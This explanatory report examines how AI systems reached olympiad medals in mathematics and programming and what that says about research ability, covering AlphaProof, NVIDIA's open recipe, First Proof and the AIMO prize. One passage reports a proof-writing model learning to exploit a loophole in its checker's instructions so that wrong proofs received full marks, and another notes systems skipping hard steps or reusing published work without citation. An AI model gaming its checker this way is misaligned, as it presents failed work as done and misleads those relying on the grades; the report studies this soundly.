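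General-purpose models have not caught up with AlphaFold's specialised successors. In late 2026 OpenAI used its GPT-6.2 model to design proteins that would bind to five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound in the laboratory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Other researchers found that Anthropic's Claude models could carry out one key stage of structure prediction. But OpenAI's models were still far behind specialised tools at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, even though six years had passed since CASP14 and AlphaFold's code and papers were freely available.

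## How much contest preparation lay behind the olympiad medals?

In competition mathematics, unlike in protein structure prediction, general-purpose models overtook specialist systems within a year. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google used two systems that could only prove mathematical statements. In 2025 OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal scores with language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English. Contest preparation is harder to spot in such models because it may consist entirely of training data that nobody outside the company has seen.

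IMO contestants, who must be under 20, face six problems in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement). They get three problems in each of two 4.5-hour sessions and must prove their answers. Each problem is worth seven points, with partial credit for incomplete proofs, so the maximum is 42. About 8% of contestants receive gold, and the threshold varies by year. In both 2024 and 2026 it was 29 points, equivalent to four complete solutions plus one point. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) gives the 2025 threshold as 35, equivalent to five complete solutions.

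The problems are new each year, so the IMO is a held-out test for any system that attempts them before solutions appear online. But they belong to a familiar genre, and a developer can train a model on thousands of similar ones. The main entries compare as follows:

| | Google, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2025 | NVIDIA, 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (gold threshold) | 28 (29) | 35 (35) | 35 (35) | 30 (29) | 42 each, by their own account (29) |
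| Time | 19 seconds to 3 days per solved problem | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Fixed limit, length not reported |
| Tools | Proof checker and geometry program | None | None | None | Not reported |
| Contest-specific material | Hand-translated problems, training on variants of each one | "Very little", says OpenAI | Collection of solutions, hints | Two specially trained models, olympiad-style marking | Not reported |
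| Graders | Two mathematicians with IMO links | Former medallists hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators | IMO graders, says NVIDIA | IMO organisers, says Xiaohongshu |
| Public material | Proofs and methods | Proofs | Proofs | Models, training data, code, proofs | Company statements |

### Proofs that a computer can check

A language model can write a convincing proof with an error that takes an expert an hour to find. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes this risk because a trusted program checks each proof. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what is left to prove. For example, to prove "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true", one tactic assumes that P and Q are true, and another splits what remains into two goals, proving Q and proving P.

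Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind built AlphaProof by adapting AlphaZero's method to Lean. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs, and a tree search tries them out. Each tactic costs one point, so short proofs score best. When a tactic splits a goal in two, AlphaProof counts only the longer branch, which gives the position a value of

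−(1 + max(T₁, T₂))

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tactics that the two parts need. A split into parts of 3 and 5 steps is worth −6, while a split into two parts of 4 steps is worth −5, although both take 8 steps in total. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

A system that learns to prove mathematical statements needs many different ones to start from, whereas every game of Go starts from an empty board. People had written relatively few statements in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language, which produced about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. AlphaProof's main training phase used about 80,000 TPU-days, nearly five times as many as AlphaStar's final league, and ran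 on newer chips.

AlphaProof also trained during the contest itself. For each problem, a generator produced a huge number of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practised on these until it could prove the original. Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on past IMO problems other than geometry, and on a held-out set from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates:

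| Average computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second, so practice on variants may not account for all of the gain. This practice is about as narrowly targeted as training can be. Still, nobody at DeepMind knew the problems in advance or wrote the variants, and the same procedure can run on any statement in Lean.

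In 2024, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved, including Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the combinatorics problems. It was also weaker in combinatorics on past IMO problems, proving 20% of those compared with over 70% in algebra and number theory.

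AlphaGeometry 2, which handled the geometry problem, combines a language model that suggests points or lines to add to the diagram with a rule-based program that works out what follows. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that it solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that it solved 84% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first AlphaGeometry. But the team had expanded the system's geometry language until it could express 88% of those problems, up from 66%, so part of the improvement may come from fitting the system to the test.

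The language model may have contributed less than it appeared to, at least in the first AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that adding points at random solved 25 of 30 past IMO problems, about as many as AlphaGeometry did. Much of that system's success therefore probably came from its rule-based program, which only works on geometry.

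The two systems together scored 28, one point short of gold. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the problems, graded the solutions. In preparation, DeepMind had written about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics for Lean. Many of these additions are now in Lean's public library, where other people can use them.

### Two gold scores in 2025

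Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's score of 35 in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his account. The model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. Three former IMO medallists hired by OpenAI independently marked each proof and agreed on the scores.

OpenAI presented its olympiad result as a by-product of general research. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". Tworek added that the same reinforcement learning system had produced OpenAI's entry in a programming contest, and that an earlier version of the system had produced the ChatGPT agent.

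In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei described a core team of three and a final sprint of about two months. His ideas had started to come together around six months earlier. Noam Brown, another member, said that spending years on a system for a single task, as with Cicero, no longer seemed the best use of their time. The team's methods let the model reason for hours, run many lines of reasoning in parallel and learn from tasks whose answers are hard to check. OpenAI was already using these techniques in other systems or planned to.

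The figures of three people and two months do not measure how much preparation the model had. Wei said that the result depended on the colleagues who ran OpenAI's pre-training, reinforcement learning and computing. The figures also do not cover the training data, and a model could have learned from a great many olympiad proofs before the sprint began without anyone on the team counting that as IMO-specific work.

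Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, also scored 35 under the same time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, disclose much more preparation. Google trained the model with extra reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it a selected collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some hints on how to approach IMO questions. The acknowledgements list more than 30 leads and key contributors, and about 50 experts who provided data and evaluations. Google counted contributors more broadly than OpenAI did, so these figures don't mean that it needed ten times as many people.

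Vinay Ramasesh, one of those contributors, later said that the solutions and hints had made no difference to the score. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* quotes him as saying that a Deep Think system without IMO tasks or contest instructions could still get the same 35 points. If he is right, this is the most useful evidence from 2025, because it is in effect the same test without the contest preparation. But his statement doesn't make clear whether this system also lacked the extra reinforcement learning, and The Decoder mentions no outside grading of its proofs.

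Both companies published their proofs, so anyone with enough mathematics can check them. The IMO confirmed that Google's were complete and correct, but said it had not examined the model or how Google ran it. OpenAI did not take part officially. Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, quotes Brown as saying that OpenAI declined an IMO invitation to a version of the contest in Lean. Outsiders have only the two companies' word for how much computation each model used, what it had trained on and whether the people running it kept to the time limit.

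OpenAI's and Google's models each solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6, which only 6 of 630 contestants solved completely. Both scores were exactly at the gold threshold, so one lost point would have meant silver. This makes it matter more that OpenAI chose its own graders, although others can use the published proofs to challenge their marks.

### Publicly available models in proof-checking loops

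The models that the public could use in July 2025 did much worse on the same problems. The testing site MathArena tried several, picking the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

Soon afterwards, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported a gold-level score from publicly available models that they had not trained. In their loop, one copy of a model writes a proof, another looks for mistakes and the first tries to fix them. According to *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), each run takes about 20 rounds, and a hard problem may need up to 100 runs. The result suggests that much of the gap between 13 and 35 points came from how long a model could work and how carefully its proofs were checked. But Huang and Yang worked after the contest, when they could keep improving the loop on the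 same six problems.

On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 different problems that Google researchers wrote in the style of the IMO, expert graders gave Huang and Yang's loop 24% when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's gold-medal model scored 65%. Both had earned at least 83% of the points at the 2025 IMO, so both did worse on these problems, but the loop's score fell much further.

On 28 of the 30 problems, the loop produced a proof that its checker gave full marks five times in a row, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced the checker's failure to a loophole in its instructions that the model writing the proofs had learned to exploit. They call the general problem a "cognitive well", in which a model keeps refining a wrong proof until the checker treats its fatal flaw as a minor error.

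Their own loop tries to avoid this by testing doubtful claims separately from the proof. Suppose a proof relies on an unproved claim that a certain sequence never repeats. The system gives the claim to fresh copies of the model, and some try to prove it while others try to disprove it. These copies aren't given the original proof, so its plausible wording can't mislead them. If one of them finds a repetition, the system includes that result in the next round, which gives the model a good reason to drop the approach.

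With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this loop scored 87.6% on the 30 problems at an average cost of about $9 per problem. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 23.8% to 85.7%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, from 15.2% to 66.7%. An automatic grader gave these scores, but its marks for two earlier Gemini models agreed closely with human experts' marks.

No one had specially trained these models for the loop, so by early 2026 IMO-style problems did not require a custom-built model. Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek may still have included a lot of olympiad mathematics in the models' ordinary training. The loop was also designed for olympiad problems, and even marked every proof out of seven.

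### NVIDIA's open recipe

NVIDIA entered the 2026 IMO officially and published most of the details that OpenAI and Google had withheld. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained two models specialized for olympiad problems from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose language model with 550 billion parameters.

The first specialist learned by imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. NVIDIA took 15,879 difficult proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write, revise and check proofs for them. This produced 414,890 training examples, nearly 70% of which taught the specialist to judge proofs, or to check such judgements, rather than write proofs.

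NVIDIA trained the second specialist with reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems. It chose problems that Nemotron 3 Ultra solved in one, two or three out of four attempts, because a model learns by comparing good attempts with bad ones, which isn't possible on problems it always or never solves. Each training run used almost 1,100 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips.

In the contest, the system worked on each problem in four steps:

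1. The general model and the two specialists write 384 proofs between them. They follow eight sets of instructions, which suggest different approaches, such as looking for a counterexample.
2. Each specialist judges every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements call it complete and correct.
3. If no proof passes, the system takes up to 16 of the best, attaches criticisms to them and has the models write 192 revised versions. It can repeat this until it has completed eight rounds.
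4. All three models mark the finalists out of seven, 16 times each, and the system submits the proof with the highest average.

Requiring unanimity makes the checkers extremely strict. On a test set of 300 mostly difficult proofs, they rejected 81% of the proofs that a jury of other companies' models judged correct and accepted only 1% of those it judged incorrect. Accepting proofs with 14 favourable judgements out of 16 would have let through 17% of the incorrect ones. The strictness is sensible because a correct proof that fails can still be revised or submitted, while an incorrect proof that passes ends the search.

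NVIDIA's system scored 30, one point above the gold threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Without those two points of partial credit, it would have scored 28 and earned silver, as Google's systems did in 2024 with four complete solutions and the same gold threshold.

The system had chosen all six of its final proofs within 100 minutes of the start of each session. The whole run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, or roughly 530 chips running for the full nine hours. The submitted proof took 12 GPU-hours for the easiest problem and 479 for another that also earned full marks. NVIDIA let the search continue on Problem 6 after the deadline, and after almost eight and a half hours the system found a proof that independent mathematicians unofficially gave 4 out of 7.

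Moshkov and colleagues also compared the models on 30 development problems, worth 210 points in total. Each model worked alone in a simpler version of the loop, writing and checking its own proofs, and the outside jury marked the results:

| System | Points from proofs accepted in round 1 | Final points |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 34 | 162 |
| Imitation specialist | 70 | 165 |
| Reinforcement-learning specialist | 47 | 180 |
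| Full contest system | 91 | 188 |

The general model got 77% of the points without specialist training, and the full contest system got 90%. The specialist trained by imitation did much better than the general model in the first round but finished only three points ahead, so its training mainly saved time. Reinforcement learning added 18 points.

These differences probably exaggerate the value of the training. NVIDIA had used the general model to sort problems by difficulty and deliberately included ten for which that model had failed to produce an accepted proof. A model tends to do somewhat better on a second try at problems it failed by bad luck, but a set chosen this way still puts that model at a disadvantage. The full system also used more computation than any single model.

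But training two different specialists did help. Counting only first-round proofs, Moshkov and colleagues found that 128 attempts by the reinforcement-learning specialist were worth 135 points. Doubling the number of attempts raised this to 139, while instead adding 64 attempts by the other specialist, which took about the same extra computation, raised it to 159. We don't know whether the general model alone could have won gold in the actual contest. The margin was one point, so even a small benefit from the specialists could have decided the medal.

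### The perfect scores of 2026

Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, announced perfect scores at the 2026 IMO, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the IMO organisers graded the submissions and that the rules prohibited human help.

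The two news reports rely on the companies' statements and quote no confirmation from the organisers, although Jurnalul presents both scores as official. In 2025, by contrast, the IMO's president publicly confirmed Google's score. The companies' claims may well be correct, but the reports don't describe how either company trained its model, so they give no information about contest preparation.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, tried the problems on four other AI systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math, and reported that all four scored 42 out of 42. If that is accurate, some publicly available models went from 13 points to full marks in one year, although on different problems.

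Das's graders were AI agents based on Claude, according to Jurnalul, and NVIDIA's experience is a reason to be careful with such marks. Both NVIDIA's own checkers and its outside jury, which included a Claude model, estimated its contest score at about 32, while the official graders gave it 30. The excess all came from Problems 3 and 6, the hardest problems and so the main obstacles to a perfect score. An error of that size could easily raise a 40 to a perfect 42, though it is too small to change whether a model counts as strong.

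### What the last adjustments added at the programming olympiad

A different NVIDIA team tested the value of some contest preparation more directly, at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the IMO. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and learn how many points each one earned.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, had trained a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, called Ultra-CC, on solutions to contest problems. In their standard pipeline, it writes 200 programs per problem, submits 10 varied ones and uses the results to guide the next round, for five rounds. For the live contest they made three changes:

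- They trained the model on solutions from a better teacher, GLM-5.2. On the 2025 problems, this raised its average score for a single attempt from 50.7% to 59.4%.
- They compressed the model so that it ran 3.7 times as fast, which lowered the single-attempt score to 52.8% but allowed many more attempts.
- In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs instead of 200, and the system ran them on test cases it had generated to choose the best 10.

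The live system scored 535.4, above the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27. NVIDIA ran it during the contest under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access, but with up to 760 chips. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official results.

After the contest, the researchers ran the standard pipeline five times on the same problems. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The live score was 13.7 points above that average but below the best standard run, so the difference could easily be luck. If those five runs are typical, NVIDIA would need roughly 40 runs of each version to reliably detect a true difference of that size. The lowest standard run scored just below the top contestant, so the result against humans is also less secure than it would seem from the live score alone.

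This comparison measures only the effect of the last adjustments. The standard pipeline still used Ultra-CC, a model trained for programming contests, in a procedure designed around the IOI's rules on submissions and feedback. The comparison therefore can't show how the original Nemotron 3 Ultra would have done in 2026.

Ficek and colleagues kept the 2025 problems out of the training data, so the results on them give some idea of how much that earlier preparation helped. With one attempt per problem, contest training raised the large model's average from 273 points to 304. With 200 attempts per problem, the contest-trained version, Ultra-CC, scored 505, while the original model scored below the 461 points of a much smaller contest-trained model. Contest training therefore added at least 44 points with 200 attempts, about three times the gap between the live run and the standard pipeline in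 2026.

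## Did olympiad gold go with broader mathematical ability?

On 1 August 2025, weeks after the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google added Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to its Gemini app. Google's Logan Kilpatrick first announced it as the model that had won gold, then corrected himself and called it a faster variation (Willison, 2025). According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), the gold-winning model could take hours over a problem, and Google gave that model only to a small group of mathematicians and academics.

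The public version reached only bronze level on the same six problems in Google's own tests. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* gives its score as 61%, or about 26 of 42 points, compared with 35 for the system that won gold. Google commissioned Epoch AI's evaluation, but the research institute kept editorial control.

Epoch AI also gave the public version of Deep Think two harder problems from the 2024 IMO, ten times each, and it solved neither. One asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a large grid with hidden monsters. Deep Think gave the correct answer, three, in four of its ten runs, but its reasoning was completely wrong. Grading only the final answers would have marked those four runs correct. AlphaProof, which Google had used to generate training data for Deep Think, had solved the other problem in 2024. Both problems were public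 before Deep Think's training ended, so a correct solution might have come from memory, but the model's failures show real limits.

OpenAI's IMO model was an unreleased experiment, and its methods reached users gradually. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT agent, which launched the same month as the IMO, already used an early form of those methods with an older base model. In September 2025, OpenAI still had an experimental reasoning model in-house, which it entered in a programming contest.

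### Programming contests

At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams have five hours to solve 12 problems, and only complete solutions count. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems in 2025, including one that no team solved. It would have come second among the 139 teams.

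OpenAI's entry solved all 12 problems, one more than the best team. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by Willison (2025), said that GPT-5 and the experimental model both wrote solutions and that the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5, which had been publicly available since August, got 11 right, so most of this performance came from a released model, although it had help choosing its answers.

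These results do not show that training in mathematics made the models better at programming, because both companies had also trained models to program. Google used reinforcement learning on extremely hard coding problems and had several copies of the model write, run and revise programs together. OpenAI said that it had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC, but it could still have trained them extensively on other programming problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the programming model that shared the IMO entry's reinforcement learning system had come second in a contest run by the programming site AtCoder, after writing code for nearly ten hours.

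### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems go far beyond school mathematics. The hardest group, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems, each with a short answer that is easy to check. The public version of Deep Think set a record in 2025 by solving 10% of them. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98%. Epoch AI had corrected errors in the problem set in June, so this score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

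OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and when GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 shared problems (25%) and 11 of the 20 withheld ones (55%). The difference could be chance, but a leak should have produced the opposite pattern. If Epoch AI still withheld a similar share in September, Astra must have solved nearly all of the withheld problems too.

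But a model can reach a correct short answer without being able to prove it. On a variant of one public sample problem, Deep Think sometimes got the right answer by working out a few small cases and guessing the general formula from them. Epoch AI designs the real FrontierMath problems to resist this shortcut, though it acknowledges that models can be quite good at such guessing. Epoch AI attributed Deep Think's progress mainly to wider knowledge of mathematics and more precise calculation, and was less sure how well the problems tested creativity.

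### First Proof

A group of academic mathematicians set up First Proof to test whether AI systems can write complete proofs for problems from current research. Anyone could enter its trial round in February 2026. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The organisers did not grade the entries or check whether people had helped produce them.

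The second round, in June, was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe collecting ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem, no human help and a limit of 24 hours. Two or three expert referees then judged each proof without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

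The authors had already tried their problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each, and the models had solved none of the final ten, so the set leaned towards problems that AI models found hard. On the other hand, eight pages is short for a research proof. Because of both choices, a system's score does not estimate how often it would succeed at research mathematics in general.

In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, scored 6 out of 10. ProofCouncil is a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that had other models check and improve ChatGPT's answers. It submitted nothing for one problem because of a technical fault. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, came second, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own came third, and a Gemini-based harness from Princeton came last after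 errors disrupted its run. Together, the four systems solved seven problems. ProofCouncil cost about $3,200 and ChatGPT alone cost $117.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of a randomly disturbed equation, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. One system found a correct proof that differed from theirs and impressed the referees. Problem 4, in geometry, had taken Larry Guth only about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made real progress on it.

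Similarity to published work seems to have mattered more. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a closely related theorem about Möbius strips. Two of them copied his terms and labels without citing the paper.

In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and other models, solved 9, and Astra alone solved 7 for $36. First Proof counts each score as two better than in June, which implies that ProofCouncil scored 7 then, not the 6 that Castelvecchi reported. The gain could reflect an easier set of problems, but each of the ten was solved by at least one system.

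The weakest result in October is the most informative about olympiad scores. A harness built on Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none of the problems. Three months earlier, a Moonshot system got a perfect score on the 2026 IMO in an informal, AI-graded test by Deedy Das. Das may have used a different model or setup, but if the score was roughly right, a developer's system can do very well at the olympiad while its model solves none of a set of short research problems.

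### Results on open problems

First Proof uses problems that somebody has already solved. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to Scientific American, experts who read the proofs closely found that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on these problems' main results for at least a decade.

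OpenAI made a much larger release on 6 October. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, or about one group for every 11 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

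The most celebrated manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians had only excluded a region that keeps narrowing further up the plane, as thezvi (2026) explains in *New Math from OpenAI*. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," said Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

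OpenAI released many of the manuscripts before mathematicians had checked them. Some came with proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, but OpenAI acknowledged that the rest might contain errors. It soon withdrew three that had no Lean proof and later corrected others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group had not endorsed them.

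It is also hard to verify how the model found the results. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but it did not publish the prompts or the computation used for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, told the magazine that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but not how much help the model had.

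In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed that he and the company's Claude model had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he posted only Lean code because the machine-generated written draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people must still check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the code adds no assumptions.

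The files passed formal checks, including those by two independent verification programs, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), but mathematicians had yet to assess them. In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided who, if anyone, should receive its $1 million prize, according to *Math*, a page on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. Alpöge supplied a central idea and credits Claude with other crucial steps. So even if the proof holds up, it shows what an expert and a model can do together, which may be more than the model could do alone.

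### Which weaknesses lasted?

The 2025 medals were weak evidence of ability on the hardest olympiad problems. Epoch AI rates the five problems that the gold-medal models solved as easy to medium by IMO standards, and the sixth, which they all failed, as extremely hard. A newer model's solution to the sixth problem would not prove much, because solutions have been online since 2025. The research results, particularly the new proof for Problem 5 and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, are better evidence that the best models have since become more inventive.

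The best systems have also narrowed the gap between correct answers and valid proofs. In June the referees repeatedly saw AI systems work through routine steps in great detail and then skip the hardest one, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the result they needed. By October ProofCouncil was writing correct proofs for nine problems out of ten, while every proof from the Kimi K3 system had major errors. Language models can now translate many written proofs into a form that a computer can check. In November *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly report on mathematics and AI, highlighted this as a change in how mathematicians work.

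The models have improved less in areas that programs can't easily check. In October the referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. They also gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative marks for clarity.

Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the definitions that make those questions manageable. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this at least as important as proving theorems, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing it. First Proof therefore can't show how good AI is at that part of research.

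### Did olympiad work cause the later progress?

Work on the olympiad may have produced the later research ability. Or general improvements in reasoning models may have led to both the medals and the research results.

Google has given some evidence that olympiad work helped. Lin and Cheng write that the ICPC result built directly on the IMO result and that Google would use innovations from both in later versions of Deep Think. AlphaProof also supplied some of Deep Think's training data. But Google has not said how much the innovations or the data improved its models.

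OpenAI's record fits general progress better. The same reinforcement learning system contributed to its IMO entry, its AtCoder entry and an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. When OpenAI launched Astra, it claimed leading results in software engineering, cybersecurity and computer use as well as mathematics. Olympiad practice could hardly have caused all of that, although it may have made the models somewhat better at mathematics.

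The order of events doesn't show which explanation is right, because research ability would have come after the medals under either one. By 2026 the companies also had newer base models, more training data, better reinforcement learning and more computing power.

Developers had also begun targeting research mathematics directly, so the later results are not due only to skills carried over from olympiad work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic used solutions to famous problems to market their models. OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars in computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one.

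General progress therefore probably explains most of the improvement, at least at OpenAI, and olympiad work may have added something in mathematics. To measure that contribution, researchers would have to train several copies of one base model, using the same amount of computation for each:

- one copy on olympiad proofs;
- one on other hard reasoning tasks, such as programming and science;
- one on more of the base model's ordinary training data.

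The copy trained on programming and science matters because long practice at any kind of reasoning might help with research mathematics. Researchers would also need to repeat each training run, because two runs of the same method can produce different results. They would then give every copy the same harness and test-time compute, and test it on unpublished research problems with anonymous grading, as First Proof does. Tests in other subjects would show how far any benefit spread.

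Ten problems would be far too few. Suppose that one copy can solve 60% of such problems and another 70%, and that exactly one of them succeeds on a quarter of the problems. Researchers would need about 200 problems for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Referees would have to grade 400 proofs for those two copies alone, about ten times as many as First Proof's referees handled in June.

NVIDIA has made part of this experiment possible by publishing the two olympiad specialists it trained from its general-purpose model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. Anyone with enough computing power could test all three on new research problems to see whether the olympiad training helps. To learn whether olympiad problems are especially useful, they would also have to train a fourth model for just as long on something else.

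## Whom did the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize draw?

OpenAI and Google did not release their 2025 olympiad models, so outsiders could not check how the models were trained. The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) pays developers to publish their models. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, founded it in November 2023 with a $10 million fund. Half of the fund is a grand prize for the first publicly shared model to perform at IMO gold-medal standard in an AIMO-approved competition, according to XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*. The other half pays for progress prizes, which teams compete for on Kaggle.

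Most of the progress prize money depended on a nearly perfect score. For the first contest, in 2024, AIMO Prize offered $1.048 million but reserved only $253,952 for the top five teams. The rest was for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both the public leaderboard, which teams could see during the contest, and the private one, which decided the prizes. No team came close, and the money rolled over. By the third contest, the prize for a nearly perfect score had grown to $1,589,248, compared with about $270,000 for first place, according to a forum post by Deleted User 968128 (2025), *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*.

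The first contest drew 1,401 people in 1,161 teams, so most entrants must have worked alone. It was the first competition for 392 of them, including 32 of the top 100 (PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024)). The third contest drew more than 4,000 teams.

### What the rules rewarded

Entries ran on Kaggle's computers without internet access, so teams could not pass the problems to a commercial model. They had to load a whole model onto the chips provided and finish all 50 problems in a few hours. To collect a prize, teams also had to publish their code, method, data and model parameters.

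Every answer was a whole number, so a computer could mark it instantly. In one geometry problem, reproduced in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), solvers must write a length as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n as the answer. If the length were 13/5, the answer would be 18.

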